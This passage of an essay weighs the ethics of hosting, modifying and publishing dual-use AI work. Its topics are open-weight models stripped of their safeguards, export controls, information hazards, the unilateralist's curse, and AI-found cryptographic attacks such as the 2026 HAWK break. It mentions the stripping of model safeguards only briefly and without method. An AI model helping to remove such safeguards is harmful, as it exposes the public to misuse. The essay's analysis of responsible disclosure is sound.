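A host, like a cloud provider, continues to supply people after it learns of a harmful use. If it discovers that someone has uploaded a model made specifically to produce abusive images of children, it knowingly allows every later download. It would lose almost nothing by deleting the file. Even a rule as lenient as the one in *Cox*, which protects services with substantial lawful uses, would give little protection to a host that knowingly offered a model with no such uses.

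Deleting one file doesn't stop people from uploading other copies. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Hosts should therefore look for altered copies and share warnings with one another.

If someone strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result, and a stranger then uses it in an attack, two free choices separate the developer from the victims. This doesn't excuse the developer if it could foresee both. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the developer and the modifier can both be complicit, though the modifier may be more so, because he deliberately removed the safeguards. Some modifiers are researchers, and others are annoyed by models that refuse innocent requests. But they can't choose who uses an altered model once they publish it, so they should ask the same questions as the original developer.

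Someone who adapts a model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers' questions, has the simpler duty of testing it again, because the extra training may have weakened its safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats someone who modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is better than a rule based only on how much computing the changes used, because someone can make a model much more dangerous with very little computing.

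### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers have released the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese law could affect what people everywhere can download. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers. Exporters of open-source technology would also get a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said preventing misuse was one of its aims, and most AI technology could still be exported freely.

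The exemption for public technology makes sense, because a government can't usefully restrict the export of something anyone abroad can already download. The simpler process for open-source exports is harder to defend as a protection against misuse. A company that deploys a model for one foreign customer knows who the customer is and may be able to end the arrangement, whereas publishing the weights supplies everyone permanently. China has other reasons to favour openness, including its benefits to users and the influence it gives Chinese developers. But if officials want to prevent misuse, they should ask for evidence of worst-case testing before a new model's weights become public, because afterwards the exemption will apply and refusing an export would achieve nothing.

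## Publishing research that others can turn to harm

Nobody can recall a published paper or a downloaded model, but a paper contains no working system. A reader who wants to do harm with it has to understand it, build something from it, and often buy equipment. Publishing also has a special claim to protection, because free discussion depends on people being able to say what they have found. Is a researcher who publishes a dangerous method like the shopkeeper who sells a knife, or like someone who merely expresses an opinion?

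### Reasons and means

In *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a state may not ban speech merely because it might persuade people that a harmful act is worth doing. If you convince me to rob a bank, my own judgment of your reasons supersedes your contribution. But if you tell me the combination of the safe, you have given me the means, as an accomplice would.

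Telling someone the combination to a lock is also speech, so the distinction that matters is not between words and objects. Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way to make nerve gas in a kitchen. Scanlon thought the law could clearly stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it could stop him from handing out cans of the gas. Either way, the inventor would greatly increase most people's power to hurt one another.

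A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare asks whether someone who advises a gang to rob a bank is less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. Perhaps the adviser is not, and Hart and Honoré accepted that people who persuade others to do harm can be responsible for it. Scanlon later gave up much of his theory. In any case, his principle limits the laws a state may make, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains, and people can speak wrongly even when no law should stop them. The dispute about persuasion also matters little for AI research, because technical papers seldom urge anybody to commit a crime. If they contribute to harm, they usually do so by giving readers the means to cause it.

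A recipe can therefore enable harm as much as a tool can, but few AI papers are much like the inventor's recipe. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. They could not have foreseen that criminals would use later models based on it to break into computers, any more than the doctor could have foreseen his patient's car accident. A paper on cheaper training is a little closer to the recipe, because its authors can expect it to help some reckless developer, though it will help everyone else too. A paper on stripping a model's safeguards is closer still, and a working attack on a particular computer system, published with its code, is the closest.

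Similar papers can fall at different points on this line depending on when they are published. Someone who publishes a better general architecture today knows far more about how people misuse AI than the transformer's inventors did, and so can foresee some misuse. But that knowledge does not make the paper any more specific, and the limits on what people owe for remote contributions still apply.

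### Hazardous information

Risks from spreading true information that could cause harm, or help someone to cause it, are what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls information hazards. The forum post *Types of information hazards* sets out his definitions, three of which are particularly relevant to AI research:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
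- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out.
- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out something dangerous that people could already have known.

Nothing in these definitions implies that researchers should keep hazardous information secret. A risk can be worth taking, and most useful chemistry carries some.

Idea hazards blur Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means. Suppose the inventor keeps his recipe secret but announces that anyone can make nerve gas in a kitchen. He has neither explained how to do it nor argued that anyone should, but he has told any chemist who wants to kill people that a recipe is worth looking for. For a good chemist, this may be most of the help that the recipe would have given.

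### Attackers and defenders

An inventor who publishes a recipe for poison gas immediately helps poisoners and does little for their victims, who can't make their lungs resistant to it. A locksmith who publishes a flaw in a popular lock helps burglars, but he also lets the owners know they should replace it. Both have only discovered something that was already true, but the locksmith has a better case for publishing because the people he endangers can remove the weakness he reveals.

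Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway, and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. It also depends on how many people will look for a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

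Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. This may not hold for AI. If a paper explains how to imitate anybody's voice from a short recording, nobody can send a fix to the people who might be deceived by a fake phone call.

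The argument that attackers would find a method on their own is a form of the replaceability argument, so a researcher who makes it should be able to say roughly when they would find it. If attackers already know the method, publishing it gives them nothing and may help defenders a great deal.

### The most optimistic researcher decides

Even careful researchers can estimate these factors wrongly, and the danger grows when several of them know the same secret. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where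 the winning bidder values the item more than everyone else did and has often paid too much.

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same method. Each has a 20% chance of misjudging whether publishing it would do more good than harm, and their mistakes are unrelated. If publication would do more harm, the method stays secret only if all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one laboratory publishes.

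| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful method | Chance of publishing a beneficial method |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, if only one has found it | 20% | 80% |
| Any of the five | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 94% |
| All five, each with a veto | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote does much better than leaving the decision to the boldest laboratory. Giving every laboratory a veto prevents nearly all the harmful publications but also blocks two-thirds of the beneficial ones, because the most pessimistic laboratory then decides. Bostrom and colleagues favour a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to one another's views, for instance by sharing their evidence or accepting a group decision.

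*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. A researcher who knows that four other groups have the same result, and that none has published it, should ask what they have noticed that she hasn't. But she may not know that they have the result, because outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is withholding a result or never found one.

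*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more sweeping objection, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. This is a good reason not to let a profession suppress unpopular opinions, but a weaker reason to let one person release a dangerous method, because its potential victims can't protect themselves by examining and rejecting it, as people can with an opinion.

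The assumption that the laboratories' mistakes are unrelated is more doubtful. Researchers read the same papers and compete for the same prizes, so they may all overrate the case for publishing. If all five laboratories always made the same mistake, the chance of publishing a harmful method would be 20% under every rule in the table, so voting would achieve nothing. Consulting somebody who has no stake in the result would help more.

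### Breaking codes in 2026

Cryptographers learn how far to trust a code by attacking it. They do this with digital signature schemes, which let a web browser, for example, check that a site is genuine. NIST, the American standards agency, has been looking for new schemes that could resist quantum computers, which may one day break most of the schemes now in use. In the message *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged researchers to attack the candidates.

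HAWK was one of these candidates. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on it that two years of expert review had missed. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

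Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its result in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the full method with demonstration code on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026).

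The case for publishing was very strong. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so attackers had no targets, and the designers could remove the danger by withdrawing it. Others would probably have found the flaw anyway. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that the researchers Van Gent and Ludo Pulles had been one modest step away from an attack. If everyone who found the flaw had kept quiet, NIST might have approved HAWK, and millions of people might have come to depend on it before a criminal found the flaw too.

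Publication also exposes mistakes. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Subtler results are harder to check. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method worked. In 2024, a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards. Bruce Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes how reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in the ninth step. If Chen had shown the work only to a government, officials might have spent years abandoning sound codes.

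Anthropic's next major results were also about lattice cryptography, and some were relevant to standards that companies were already adopting. Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes CIRG as a group of 21 cryptographers who advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. Anthropic published the results two weeks later, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day.

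CIRG explained that the new attack needed a large quantum computer and, against the new standards, far more computation than the best earlier attacks. It expected others to improve the attack, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old ones much more easily. Without this advice, a company that saw only an alarming headline might have stayed with a weaker system.

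More dangerous findings became public in December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them, and did not publish their methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

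Unlike HAWK, these systems are in use. People can protect themselves by switching to the new standards, but it will be a long time before everybody has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to switch their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and small businesses will surely be slower. Switching also can't protect an encrypted message that somebody has already copied and kept until a way to read it appears. Publishing the methods now would help attackers much more than defenders, so the companies were right to withhold them.

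They can't count on the secret lasting, though. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. The two companies did at least avoid one cause of the unilateralist's curse by reporting to the same government. Neither could have known from the other's silence that it was withholding findings, but officials who heard from both could compare the findings and help coordinate a response.

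### Should the research itself stop?

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. He could not establish whether all of them had agreed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. According to that report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, is also considering requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, and giving itself the first look at significant findings. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

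The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down discovery. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that decades of open scrutiny have made codes strong. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

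Goldwasser is right that whether to research a method and whether to publish it are separate decisions. But a thief can steal an unpublished method from a company's computers. A pause in research removes that risk only for methods the company has not yet discovered. It also keeps defenders from learning which other codes are weak, while foreign laboratories continue to look. The case for a pause therefore weakens as the company's security improves. A small team working on isolated computers could continue much more safely than a whole research department.

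### Delay, withholding and warning

Delaying publication gives defenders time, but this helps only if they know they need to act. For ordinary software flaws, Google's security researchers normally give the maker 90 days before they publish. That would be far too short for replacing encryption used by organisations all over the world. Promising silence until the last organisation has finished would also be a mistake, because someone else may find the method of breaking the encryption first. A better plan is to set a publication date, review it as defenders make progress, and publish sooner if attackers start using the method.

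Researchers who fear that a rival will publish first and take the credit can post a cryptographic fingerprint of their paper, a short code that reveals nothing about its contents but can later prove that they had already written it. This takes almost no time or money, so the fear of losing credit is a poor reason to rush publication.

Partial disclosure works best against people who could not fill the gaps themselves. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned that a model for designing medicines could also design poisons, but they did not publish the new molecules it had proposed. They accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. They acknowledged that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them. A skilled chemist with a similar model might therefore need only the warning. In the case of HAWK,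 too, researchers one step from an attack would have gained a great deal just from hearing that one existed.

Withholding a method also makes it harder for others to check, but not always impossible. If an attack recovers keys, outsiders can test it by making up their own keys and asking the researchers to find them, without seeing the method. This wouldn't work for an attack like the one on AES, which nobody can run in practice, so the researchers would have to show the method to a few trusted experts.

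The strongest duty is to warn the people exposed, who may have no other way to find out. For HAWK, this meant telling the designers. For the weaknesses announced in December, it means telling everyone who relies on the old codes, and the companies could do this without explaining the attack. The warning was still an idea hazard. Rival laboratories could learn from it that there was something to find, and naming the safe standards narrowed the search. But without the warning, people wouldn't know that they needed to replace the weak codes.

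Telling a government is not enough if it has its own reasons to keep quiet. The NSA can use a weak code to read its enemies' messages, so a rule that showed it every finding first would also let it delay the warning. In 2017, attackers locked computers in British hospitals using a stolen NSA tool, which exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for years. Researchers who report a finding to an intelligence agency should therefore also tell someone whose only job is defence, and agree on a deadline for telling the public.

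None of this would let Scanlon's inventor publish responsibly. Delay is useless if no defence will ever exist, and a warning would only worry ordinary people, who could not act on it. He should share the recipe only with those who could restrict the ingredients or prepare an antidote.
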